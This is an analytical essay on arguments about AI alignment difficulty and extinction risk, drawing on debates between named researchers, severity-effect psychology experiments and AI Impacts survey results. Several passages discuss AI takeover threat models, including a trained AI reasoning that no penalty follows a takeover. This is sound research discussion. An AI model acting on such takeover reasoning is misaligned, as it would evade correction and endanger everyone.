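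In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones too powerful to stop. Without a sudden jump in intelligence, developers might keep using each generation to help align the next. Kraus separates the difficulty of alignment from whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over and what will happen in the world before one exists. He also thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly accepts that an AI takeover is plausible and rejects only the claim that it is more than 98% likely.

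The supplement gives a good reason to think that tests on weaker systems could mislead. That reason doesn't show how often they would, and the word "probably" in the conclusion depends on how often they would.

### Caution under ignorance

In a discussion on the EA Forum, someone suggested to the AI researcher Richard Ngo that building powerful AI is an easier technical problem than aligning it. Ngo replied that nobody knows that. He argued that only a few years before people achieved flight or nuclear energy, eminent scientists would have called all sorts of things easier.

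Another correspondent argued from the stakes that it is reckless to push ahead without knowing whether solving alignment or building powerful AI is easier, because solving alignment too early does no harm, while building powerful AI too early could be disastrous. Ngo agreed, and added that he had disputed only the factual claim about which problem is easier. Both were right, but they were answering different questions. The possibility of disaster is a reason for caution even when no one knows which problem is easier.

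The correspondent did also think that alignment was probably hard:

1. Nobody knows whether alignment will turn out to be easy or hard. (difficulty)
2. There are more ways for it to be hard than for it to be easy. (difficulty)
3. The chance that it is hard is therefore better than even. (conclusion about difficulty)

This argument doesn't depend on the stakes, so it doesn't confuse the two questions. Its flaw is that the count depends on how the possibilities are divided. Dividing "hard" into needing a new theory, needing fifty years and being impossible gives three ways for alignment to be hard and one for it to be easy, but dividing "easy" by the method that works gives four or five ways for it to be easy. There are also far more ways to build a bridge that falls down than one that stays up, but most bridges stay up because engineers don't pick designs at random.

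The correspondent also had better reasons. Alignment research looked underdeveloped, and engineering projects hardly ever go more smoothly than people expect. Finally, the correspondent expected people to fumble even if the technical side proved surprisingly easy. This last reason is a prediction about human behavior, and it could be correct even if any competent team could align an AI in a month.

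### Too much at stake to fail

Optimists can also start from the stakes. The writer of *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* came to the book with the view that technology companies are the most relentless profit-seekers in history and that "Killing all of humanity is not profitable". As an argument, it runs:

1. Human extinction would be a total loss for any company. (stakes)
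2. Companies try very hard to avoid losses. (conduct)
3. Companies are therefore unlikely to cause human extinction. (conclusion about risk)

The reviewer lost some of this confidence after reading the book and ended up unsure. The argument infers effort from high stakes, which is sometimes reasonable, but it leaves out difficulty. Shipowners rarely profited from shipwrecks either, yet ships sank regularly for centuries, because people can want a ship to stay afloat without knowing how to build one that will. The argument also needs the premise that companies can recognize a dangerous system and know how to make it safe.

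The incentive is also weaker than it looks, because a company can profit from taking a small risk of killing everyone, even though actually killing everyone would be unprofitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion can gain $100 billion by releasing a system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Extinction would wipe out the company's value, so the expected loss to its shareholders is about $10 billion, far less than the gain. This calculation leaves out the billions of other people who might die. The directors would die too, which may matter more to them than the share price, but not if they believe that a rival will release a similar system next month anyway.

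*Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarizes a better version of the optimistic argument, from Paul Christiano. He thought at the time that people didn't care much about AI risk because the case for it was not very compelling. Nobody wants to build an unaligned AI, so if researchers could produce more convincing arguments, people would take the problem more seriously. Even finding out that alignment is impossible would help, because everyone could then more easily agree not to build dangerous systems.

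In Christiano's version, the good effects come from people's knowledge of the danger, which can grow, whereas in the reviewer's version they come from the danger itself. Christiano's version also allows difficulty and risk to move in opposite directions. For example, if engineers prove that a bridge can't carry traffic, they have shown that the problem of driving across it is unsolvable, but fewer people will die on it. The argument depends on convincing evidence arriving before the first dangerous system. If people are first convinced by the catastrophe itself, the high stakes will motivate them too late.

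Christiano's reasons for thinking that alignment might be manageable do not depend on how much is at stake. He argues that the lack of a known solution is not very strong evidence that alignment is impossible, and that if no clean solution exists, the work may consist of a long list of fairly easy tasks.

### From easy alignment to low risk

Other writers start from the difficulty and draw conclusions about the danger. In *AI is easy to control*, the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, quotes and answers them in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). The parts that Byrnes discusses fit together like this:

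1. Developers can read and adjust every number inside an AI, which nobody can do with a human brain. (difficulty)
2. If an AI secretly planned to kill people, training would tend to dismantle the plan and reuse that part of the network for something that improves its performance. (difficulty)
3. Developers can repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the AI's memory each time. (difficulty)
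4. AI is therefore easy to control. (conclusion about difficulty)
5. AI is therefore very unlikely to cause human extinction. (conclusion about risk)

Everything up to the fourth step is independent evidence about difficulty, since developers could read and adjust the numbers inside a model just as easily if nothing were at stake. Byrnes disputes some of it, arguing that a brain-like AI that keeps learning while it works would be a slightly different system after every experiment, so developers couldn't simply reset it and try again. He also thinks the essay would stop applying if companies trained future AI in a very different way from today's language models. Belrose denies this and says the argument covers almost any system whose inner workings developers can adjust directly.

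Soares raises two more doubts in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. Soares argues that people's first scientific theories have a poor record under hard tests, and that with AI "you die if you get it wrong", so nobody can retrain the system and try again. Only the poor record is evidence that Belrose and Pope are mistaken about how AI works. The lack of a second chance makes a mistake more serious, as with the bottle of water.

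Byrnes's strongest objection is to the last step. He says that whether alignment has an easy technical solution and whether AI will take over are "not the same question", because people might have a solution and not use it. He expects somebody to deliberately build an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, perhaps to win a war or get rich. He expects others to build one because they trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or just to see what happens. Well-controlled and out-of-control systems would then exist side by side, and the outcome would depend on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence. Byrnes leans towards thinking humanity would lose, and he doesn't believe anyone who considers the matter carefully could put the chance of a catastrophic takeover as low as 1%.

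That last claim is too strong. Byrnes calls the question of defence complicated and uncertain, and his list of reckless motives shows that some people will probably build dangerous systems, but not that those systems would win. But he is right that Belrose and Pope need another premise, such as that nearly everyone able to build a dangerous AI will use the easy methods, or that those who use them can protect everyone else.

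Holden Karnofsky offers a premise of this kind in *Success without dignity*, which treats alignment and deployment as separate problems. The alignment problem is to make sure the first very powerful AI systems, roughly at human level, are safe. Karnofsky thinks this could turn out to be trivial or fiendishly hard. The deployment problem is to stop anyone in the world from releasing an irrecoverably dangerous system after safe ones exist. If alignment is cheap and easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones, which would put people in a good position to deal with deployment. This gives critics a specific reason to examine for why easy alignment would lower the risk, and they might ask whether many aligned systems could stop a few reckless ones.

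A contributor to a forum debate argued more directly from easy alignment to safety, claiming that an AI trained to be harmless would expect a penalty for taking over the world and so would not try. A critic pointed out that after a takeover nobody would be left to apply the penalty. This is one of the few cases where the consequences of failure directly affect difficulty, because training works partly by correcting bad behaviour and a takeover would end the corrections. The contributor replied that this was an engineering problem that engineers could solve. That may be true, but the danger also depends on whether they solve it in time.

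Even if Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate is right, the danger is still serious. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone comes to 83 million expected deaths, roughly as many people as died in the Second World War. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI is "not worth worrying about" because it is "easy to control", and Belrose and Pope don't do so. They call the risk worth considering.

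### A steam engine that has to work the first time

Michael Dickens attacks the inference from easy to safe more directly in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026), whose full title adds that "we likely still die". The comparison comes from the scale of difficulty that has P versus NP near the top. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but it was 1769 before Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. Cugnot left out the brakes, which no pump had ever needed, and allegedly drove the vehicle into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine having to build such a vehicle in 1765, with only the pumps to learn from, when any mistake in the design would be fatal. The argument is roughly:

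1. Suppose that alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine. (difficulty, granted for the sake of argument)
2. A new stage of a technology can bring problems that no earlier stage had. (difficulty)
3. With superintelligence, one such problem could kill everyone before anybody fixed it. (stakes)
4. AI companies and governments do not take the danger seriously enough. (conduct)
5. Extinction is therefore still likely. (conclusion about risk)

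The general idea is sound, since careless people can fail at an easy job. Dickens describes one future in which the leading company aligns an AI that is almost powerful enough to kill everyone, but its methods don't fully carry over to the next system. In another, alignment is fairly easy, but the first company to build a superintelligence doesn't take enough care. Dickens thinks none of the leading companies has credibly shown that it would do the right thing.

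However, the second premise partly contradicts the first. One commenter asked whether a world where alignment is like the steam engine is just a world where nobody has to get it right the first time. Another said that the scale's measure of difficulty already includes the danger of losing control before fixing the faults, and called the title misleading. If difficulty means the work needed to reach a stated standard, they have a point. Inventors had about seventy years of breakdowns between Savery's pump and Cugnot's vehicle. A vehicle that had to work on its first journey, including its brakes, would have been much harder to build.

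Dickens's own estimate shows how much depends on this. If alignment is easy and the methods also carry over to superintelligence, people are "probably okay", and Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at an off-the-cuff 10%. If the methods don't carry over, the danger is far greater. Let q be the chance that they don't, and suppose that everyone dies whenever they don't. The total chance of extinction is then

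0.1(1 − q) + q = 0.1 + 0.9q

which exceeds 50% only if q is more than about 44%. If people would survive 30% of the failures, q has to be more than two-thirds. So Dickens can call extinction likely only by also believing that alignment methods have a good chance of breaking down at the last stage, which is the same technical claim that Yudkowsky and Soares need. Dickens's reason for believing it is that nobody can predict how a mind will think if it can out-think them. A commenter objected that this shows only that new problems are possible at each step, and that people have taken many steps without meeting a catastrophic one.

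The 10% figure better illustrates Dickens's main point because it applies when the technical work has gone as well as anyone could reasonably hope, and it still comes to 830 million expected deaths.

Dickens's critics also distinguished between an unacceptable risk of failure and a likely failure. The AI companies intend to have AI systems do much of the remaining alignment research. Dickens doubts this plan partly because nobody knows what these systems will be like or how to tell whether their research is succeeding. One commenter agreed that the risk was unacceptably high and thought most people working on alignment would say the same, but added that this is a very different standard from a chance of failure above 50%. A 5% chance of a plane crashing, for example, is unacceptable even though a crash is unlikely.

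### One per cent of a huge loss

*You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a conversation with an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default, meaning without any special effort. Whenever the researcher told people this, they asked whether the chance was really more than 99%, and whether it wasn't worth carrying on for the sake of the other 1%. Their argument was:

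1. Failing to align AI would be an enormous loss. (stakes)
2. The chance of success by default is no more than about 99%. (difficulty)
3. The expected loss is therefore still enormous. (risk)
4. Alignment should therefore remain the researcher's first priority. (priority)

The first three steps are fine. As the post concedes, "1% of huge is huge". Nobody in the conversation claimed that alignment is hard because so much depends on it, and the friends may have accepted that alignment will probably be easy. But they missed that the researcher's news should change something, since by the post's reckoning it had just made a top priority arguably 100 times less important.

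The factor of 100 assumes that the researcher had previously thought failure almost certain. If their estimate of the chance of failure fell from 10% to 1%, the expected loss would fall only tenfold. The value of one more person's work can also change by a different factor from the expected loss. On the logistic curve, a small extra effort raises the chance of success equally little at 1% and at 99%. If a researcher's estimate of the chance of success rose from 1% to 99%, the expected loss would fall about a hundredfold, but the value of another month's work would stay the same. If the estimate rose from 50% to 99%, the expected loss would fall fiftyfold and the value of extra work about 25-fold.

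So the friends could be right that the researcher should carry on, but this doesn't follow from the size of the loss alone. They would need to compare the work with the researcher's other options. The post suggests alternatives such as studying how society can use powerful AI responsibly, how to keep it secure, and how to avoid mistreating AI systems that might be able to suffer. All of these matter more if alignment is likely to go well, because people will then live with the results.

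A commenter replied that alignment by default is a minority opinion and that people collectively don't know how hard the problem is. The post's writer agreed that nobody should be 99% confident after taking other people's views into account, and suggested spreading effort across the possibilities. If alignment might well be easy, plans that make sense only in the most desperate case are less appealing. The writer's example is a single winning AI project that races ahead because it trusts only itself to be safe.

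The friends' question would work just as well with 99.9% or 99.99% as with 99%, as long as the loss is large enough. Then no discovery about how hard alignment is, short of certainty, could change anyone's priorities, and there would be little reason to find out.

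## Psychological experiments on judging importance, difficulty and probability

People seldom write out their premises before deciding how hard or how dangerous something is. Their impression of its difficulty can affect their impression of its danger, and vice versa, without any argument linking them. Psychologists have tested whether a task seems important because it feels hard, and whether an event seems more probable when its consequences are worse (the severity effect).

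### When a choice feels hard

In *Decision Quicksand*, Sela and Berger (2012) asked 80 people whether important decisions should generally be more difficult than unimportant ones, and 91% said yes. Sela and Berger suspected that people also reason backwards, concluding that a trivial choice must matter when it turns out to be unexpectedly hard.

In the first experiment, 121 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, chose an assignment. Some had an easy choice between two, one of which was better in almost every way, and others had a harder choice among four that involved trade-offs. Half the workers believed their choice was final, which made it important, and the other half believed they could switch at any time. The harder choice took longer in both cases, but the increase was greater when the choice was unimportant (from 20.2 seconds to 47.8) than when it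 was important (from 28.8 to 40.5).

Four options take longer to read than two, so in the next experiment Sela and Berger made the choice feel harder without changing the options. They asked 264 people to choose between two flights, and showed some of them the details in small, faint type. When the trip was for an unimportant meeting, the faint type lengthened the decision from 36 seconds to 51 and raised people's rating of how much it mattered from 3.6 to 5.1 out of 7. When the meeting was important, people took 45 seconds with either type. The effect largely vanished when people were warned that the type might be hard to read (38 seconds, and a rating of 4.1), because they no longer took the feeling of difficulty as a sign that the choice mattered.

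In a further study of 183 people, faint type made them keener to see more options before an unimportant choice, which would make the choice harder still. Finally, 261 students imagined choosing between two university courses while watching a clock, which for some ran four times too fast. Faint type lengthened an unimportant decision from 29 seconds to 47 with the normal clock, and from 28 seconds to 75 with the fast one, perhaps because students who thought they had already spent a long time on the choice decided that it deserved more.

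These effects are modest. In the first two experiments, the extra slowing of unimportant choices accounted for only 3–4% of the variation in how long people took. The experiments changed how much people cared about choosing well at that moment, but Sela and Berger allow that people's view of the wider issue may stay the same. The effect was also weak or absent when people expected the choice to be important from the start, and most people who work on AI alignment already think it is important. If the effect occurs in research at all, it is more likely to affect someone who gets stuck on a minor technical detail for months and comes to believe that the whole field depends on it.

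Difficulty can also make people give up. Oyserman, Elmore and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding People to Interpret Their Experienced Difficulty as Importance*, asked 129 students at the University of Michigan to rate four statements about schoolwork. One group's statements described a task that feels difficult as important, and the other group's described it as impossible. On a short test of abstract reasoning afterwards, the "important" group got 53% of the answers right and the "impossible" group 43%. The "important" group also solved more problems per minute, by 0.4 standard deviations. In a second study, of 163 younger pupils, those who had read neither kind of statement did no better than those who had read about impossibility. These experiments show that how people interpret difficulty can affect their performance, but they don't test whether difficulty makes a task seem more important.

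Which interpretation comes to mind first may depend on culture. O'Donnell, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Is Difficulty Mostly About Impossibility?*, asked 390 Americans, 397 Indians and 365 Chinese people to sort definitions and synonyms of "difficulty" as closer to impossibility or to importance. The Americans leaned towards impossibility, but the Indians and Chinese did not clearly do so. A randomly chosen American would lean further towards impossibility than a randomly chosen Indian 69% of the time, and than a randomly chosen Chinese person 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

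O'Donnell and colleagues also found that in English-language books, "difficult" and "difficulty" appear with words for impossibility nearly eight times as often as with words for importance. This is weaker evidence, since difficult and impossible are next to each other on the same scale and writers naturally mention them together. When the Americans thought about their own goals, they agreed more that difficulty signals importance (about 4.3 on a six-point scale) than that it signals impossibility (about 3).

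Success may also change how people interpret difficulty. In *Believing that difficulty signals importance improves school outcomes*, Burbidge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) followed 818 Chinese pupils through the move to secondary school. Those who scored higher on a placement test later agreed more strongly that difficulty signals importance, even after the researchers controlled for the pupils' earlier beliefs. So hearing that alignment is hard might make one person more eager to work on it and convince another that it is hopeless, but neither reaction is evidence about how hard alignment is.

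### Poisoned apples and falling bombs

An AI catastrophe would have terrible consequences, so it matters whether the severity of an event is enough by itself to raise people's estimates of its probability. This is hard to test with real events, because the worst ones tend to be rarer than mild ones and also get more news coverage.

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) avoided the problem by showing the probability as a picture. *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009) describes the method in full. Participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree, with the bad trees in yellow. Some read that the bad apples were sour, and others that they were fatally poisonous. Everyone then estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random.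 Both groups saw the same grids, which had too many cells to count quickly, so the researchers could attribute any systematic difference between their estimates to the story.

People who read about poison gave higher estimates. The researchers analysed answers from 73 people in the first experiment, and from 100 and 227 in two repeats. Severity explained 9%, 4% and 2% of the variation between people in the three experiments. Calculated from the published statistics, the increase in the average estimate was about 5 percentage points in the first experiment and about 3 in each repeat.

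The effect disappeared when Harris told a different story, in which a bomber running out of fuel had to drop its bomb. The bomb would land either in a river or on the ground beside it. People gave it about the same chance of hitting the ground whether the ground was a crowded city or empty fields. Harris ran two versions, with 61 and 110 people in the analysis, and neither showed an effect of severity.

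Harris thought the difference might be that the farmer could still act, by keeping his daughter out of the orchard, while the pilot had no choice left. To test this, the researchers gave 192 people the story about poisonous apples with one of two additions. Some read that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk to his daughter, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. Others read that there was nothing more he could do. Estimates were about 3 points higher when he could still act, although the apples were equally deadly in both versions.

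Another experiment, with 205 people, involved debris falling from training aircraft. Greater severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a training site and wanted to know the danger, but not when only one site was available. This evidence is weaker, because the usual statistical test did not show that having a choice of site changed the effect of severity. The support came from narrower tests of the pattern the researchers had predicted.

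### Leaning towards the cheaper mistake

Harris and colleagues explain their results by asymmetric loss, meaning that one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If the farmer underestimates the danger, his daughter may die, but if he overestimates it, he may put up a fence he didn't need. Someone unsure of the true figure can protect the daughter by estimating high, whereas no estimate can protect the city under the bomber.

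It is possible to work out how far a person should lean. Suppose each percentage point of underestimate costs a, and each point of overestimate costs b. Let F be the chance, on the person's own evidence, that the true figure is below the one they report. A slightly higher report saves a per point if the true figure is above it and costs b per point if the true figure is below it. It is therefore worth raising the report until

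a(1 − F) = bF

which gives F = a/(a + b). If the two mistakes cost the same, F is 0.5 and the person should report the middle of their range. If underestimates cost nine times as much, F is 0.9. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60% should then report 58%. If their range runs from 10% to 90%, they should report 82%. The less they know, the further they should lean, and someone who knows the exact figure shouldn't lean at all.

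Leaning can be sensible when the number is used directly to make a decision. But 82% is misleading as a report of what this person believes, since they think the true figure is as likely to be below 50% as above it. Leaning also causes errors if someone else takes the stakes into account again. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 10% chance of bursting, but reports 20% because a flood would kill 1,000 people. A planner who multiplies the reported probability by the number of deaths gets 200 expected deaths instead of 100.

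The farmer doesn't need to exaggerate to be careful. If 5% of the trees are poisonous, that is reason enough to keep his daughter out, and he gains nothing by believing it is 10%.

People may be biased without knowing it. Harris suspects that bias changes what people actually believe, and cites a bargaining experiment in which buyers and sellers of a used truck privately guessed the other side's limit. Their guesses were too favourable to themselves, although their opponents never saw the guesses and there was no obvious reason to pretend. When both sides revealed their real limits at the end, some people concluded that their opponents were lying.

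### Weather warnings and repeat experiments

Severity also affects how people understand words for probability. They interpret "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" as a higher probability when it describes a rise in sea level that would submerge an island than when it describes a rise that high cliffs would protect the island from.

Professional forecasters show a similar tendency when they turn numbers into words. In two studies, 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia read descriptions of the damage that heavy rain might do, each with a numerical chance such as 60–80%. They issued warnings by marking a grid with separate axes for severity and likelihood, so they could show that the damage would be severe without exaggerating its likelihood. But in the main study, forecasters in Indonesia and Vietnam chose higher likelihood categories for severe damage than for minor damage with the same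 numerical chance.

The main study found no significant difference in Malaysia or the Philippines. A pilot study had found the effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, so the differences between countries may not be reliable. In all four countries, forecasters who rated the damage as more severe tended to choose a higher likelihood. Yet when forecasters had to choose openly between a warning that raised the likelihood because of severity and one that didn't, only 17–32% of them, depending on the country, chose the warning with the raised likelihood.

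Later laboratory results are mixed. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, found the severity effect among 389 Americans who judged dice throws and the chance that a falling container would poison a city's water. They then described a game to 200 people in London. A bag holds six counters, one of them red, and a player draws a counter four times, putting it back after each draw. People put the chance of drawing red at least once at 46% on average when the player would lose £5 for it, and at 37% when no money was involved. They repeated the experiment with clearer instructions and found no overall effect among the 189 people they analysed.

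The true chance of drawing red at least once is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%, so the higher estimates in the first version were more accurate, even though the stakes had raised them. The result fits poorly with the asymmetric-loss explanation, because a player drawing counters has no decision to make. Whether severity affects estimates only when people can act is therefore less settled than the orchard experiments suggest.

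A rival explanation has less support. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that people mistake the excitement of high stakes for a sign that the outcome is likely. This should raise their estimates for very good outcomes as well as very bad ones. But de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce Vosgerau's results, and their combined analysis favoured no effect. Harris had also found no effect for good outcomes in an experiment where people judged the chance of winning either a £9,820 watch or a £9.99 paperweight.

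The severity of an outcome also affects judgments made afterwards. In ten experiments with 2,043 people, Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* found that people thought harm had been more probable if they knew it had happened than if the outcome was neutral. After a serious AI accident, people might therefore overestimate how likely it had looked beforehand.

People think a 1 in 100 chance is greater than a 10 in 1,000 chance, although the two are equal. Clelland and Haigh, in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, tested whether this error depends on how bad the outcome is and concluded that it doesn't.

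### Ignoring the probability

Probability neglect, a term popularized by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is the separate mistake of hardly using a probability estimate, even an accurate one, when deciding how much to worry or what to pay for protection. In an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said how much they would pay to avoid a short, painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for avoiding a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for avoiding a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the median answers were $1 and $18.

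Correcting someone's probability estimate helps if the severity of the outcome has pushed it up, but makes little difference if they are ignoring the probability. People sometimes ignore probabilities when an outcome is frightening, but in some medical judgments they paid more attention to the stated probabilities as the outcome seemed worse.

Someone who worries about a 1% chance of human extinction may have multiplied 1% by eight billion lives, so their worry alone doesn't show probability neglect. A better sign would be their worrying just as much, and paying just as much to prevent extinction, if the chance were one in a billion.

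### How far this applies to AI

None of these experiments tested AI researchers or asked anyone how much work a technical problem would take. The closest match is between the orchard experiments and estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because such a catastrophe would be extremely severe, people may still be able to prevent it, and they often ask for estimates to decide what to do. It is reasonable to expect some bias in these estimates, although survey questions that mix likelihood with severity would make it hard to detect.

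The orchard experiments shifted estimates by only 3 to 5 points, but participants could see the answer on the screen. Nobody can look up the chance of an AI catastrophe, and by the calculation above, greater uncertainty gives people reason to shift their estimates further. A shift of 3 points could raise someone's estimate from 1% to 4%, quadrupling the expected deaths, but it is far too small to explain why some people say 1% and others say more than 98%.

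The severity effect also poorly explains disagreements between people who see the same stakes. Boaz Barak and the defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's book roughly agree that AI could cause human extinction, so that prospect should raise both sides' estimates. Their estimates could still err in different directions if they disagree about whether overestimating or underestimating the risk is worse. For example, someone who fears that a false alarm would let a reckless rival take the lead has a reason to favor a lower estimate.

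The experiments are less directly relevant to estimates of difficulty. A manager might say that a project needs 30 person-years after privately estimating 20, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. This would also be a response to asymmetric loss, but the orchard results don't show that AI researchers inflate their estimates this way or how large the effect would be.

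In a direct test, two groups of machine-learning researchers would read the same description of an AI system and the same required failure rate. One group would read that the system will run a power grid, and the other that it will write crossword puzzles. Both would estimate the person-years needed to reach that failure rate. If the power-grid group gave higher estimates, the difference would have to come from the stakes.

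## What surveys of researchers show

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has separate questions about importance and difficulty, although a survey can't vary the stakes as an experiment can. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, sending it to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences.

### Three questions about one problem

Respondents first read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable AI will pursue whatever goal people give it, but that the goal may not match human values, and the AI may push anything the goal leaves out to an extreme. The result is that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents then say whether this is an important problem, and how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is, both compared with other problems in AI.

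*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what about 1,300 researchers said about the alignment problem in 2023. Of these, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% called it harder or much harder than other AI problems. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on than other AI problems, while 30% thought it less valuable and the rest saw no difference, according to the full answers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

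The table also includes the earlier answers, from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and, for 2016, from the blog Slate Star Codex.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Harder or much harder than other AI problems | lower | 57% | 57% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Less or much less valuable to work on today | 63% | 40% | 30% |

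Grace and colleagues chart the 2016 answers about difficulty without giving the percentages, but they report that researchers rated the problem as less difficult then. Changes of a few points between 2022 and 2023 mean little, because only 738 people took the 2022 survey and not all of them saw these questions.

The biggest change is in how valuable researchers think the work is today. A shift in when they expect advanced AI seems to explain little of this, since between 2016 and 2022 their combined forecast for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Having language models to experiment on by 2022 may have mattered more.

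The latest published answers date from October 2023, as the 2024 results had still not appeared by mid-2026. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published a few months later, listed them as "coming soon" and still did in June 2026.

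### What separate answers reveal

Suppose two researchers both decline to work on alignment. One thinks little would go wrong if nobody solved it. The other thinks a great deal would go wrong, but that nobody has a promising way to start. If a survey asked only whether alignment deserves more work, both would say no. Asking separately about importance and difficulty would reveal how their views differ. It would also suggest that evidence of harm might change the first researcher's mind, while a promising method might change the second's.

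The 2023 answers are consistent with each other. A problem can be important and hard yet no more valuable to work on than others, because its difficulty can offset its importance. Slate Star Codex interpreted the 2016 answers similarly. That year, 70% of researchers thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other AI problems. The blog suggested that they found the danger plausible but saw little point in working on it yet, and that this may have affected their answers about importance.

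In another part of the 2023 survey, 1,345 people rated how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, came top, with 86% choosing substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern. Hardly anyone can think that deepfakes are worse than a catastrophe, so presumably many think them far more likely. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, the answers can't show whether people consider a scenario especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. They also can't show whether people who expect a catastrophe think alignment is hard or think companies won't bother with it.

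Researchers may also disagree about what "important" means. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* calls it crazy not to put alignment among the field's most important problems. The discussion there also includes Richard Hamming's definition, under which a problem is important because "you have a reasonable attack", whatever its consequences. By that definition, someone who thinks failure would be catastrophic but sees no way to begin should call alignment unimportant. If many respondents use Hamming's definition, their answers about importance also reflect how hard they think alignment is.

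In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. This does not conflict with the finding that 31% thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other AI problems. The priority question compares safety research with its present level, so a person can want a small field to grow without thinking that its problems matter more than others. The question also covers much more than alignment, including public policy.

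### Whether the same people gave both answers

The totals don't show how many people called the problem both important and hard. If 54% said one and 57% said the other, the share who said both is at least 11%, because the two groups add up to 111%, and at most 54%. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 31%.

Grace and colleagues report the answers about importance and difficulty separately and give no correlation between them, but anyone could calculate it from the anonymized data they have published. The simplest check would be to compare how often people called the problem hard among those who thought it very important and among everyone else. The published total is consistent with 70% and 42%, respectively, but also with 57% in both groups.

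A large gap between the groups wouldn't prove that researchers infer difficulty from the stakes. Greater capability raises both the stakes and the difficulty, so anyone who expects AI to become very capable has reason to rate both highly. Some people also choose the top of every scale. But if there were no gap, it would be difficult to argue that researchers call alignment hard mainly because they find it alarming.

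Slate Star Codex did not have individual answers for 2016, so it roughly estimated the share of experts who held three views at once. About 50% gave at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, about 40% thought such AI would probably improve itself explosively, and 70% accepted Russell's argument. If these opinions are unrelated, multiplying the percentages gives 14% who held all three. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from zero to 40%.

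### What "harder than other problems" leaves out

The 57% figure comes from a question comparing alignment with other AI problems, so it doesn't measure how much work alignment needs. A problem could be harder than most in AI and still take only a few hundred person-years. The question also doesn't define success, so one respondent may have imagined an AI that usually does what its users want, and another an AI that never causes a disaster.

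The wording may also have raised the difficulty ratings. Respondents rated the problem's difficulty shortly after reading Russell's argument, which describes human values as "very difficult to pin down". They also answered the question about importance first, which may have affected their difficulty ratings. AI Impacts could test both effects by removing the phrase for some respondents and changing the question order for others.

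Small differences in wording have had large effects elsewhere in the survey. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. When respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

Russell's passage doesn't mention death or extinction, and describes the bad outcome only as possibly "highly undesirable", so it gives respondents little reason to overstate the difficulty because the stakes are high. The stakes may still have affected their answers, because they had probably already answered a question that gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

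### Asking people who work on AI safety

Alignment researchers are a smaller and more committed group than authors at AI conferences. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and found that they did not think the field was on track to solve alignment. Their pessimism deserves attention because they know the technical work better than most AI researchers do.

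But whether a field is on track depends on its staff, money and remaining time as well as on how hard the problem is. Someone who thinks alignment needs five more years and expects powerful AI in three would say the field is not on track, and so would someone who thinks alignment needs a century. If AI progress slowed, the first person might become an optimist without learning anything new about alignment.

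*Expert Survey (2025)* asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of individual research areas separately, each on a five-point scale. It then multiplied the average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for example, got 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, giving a score of 19.70. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities.

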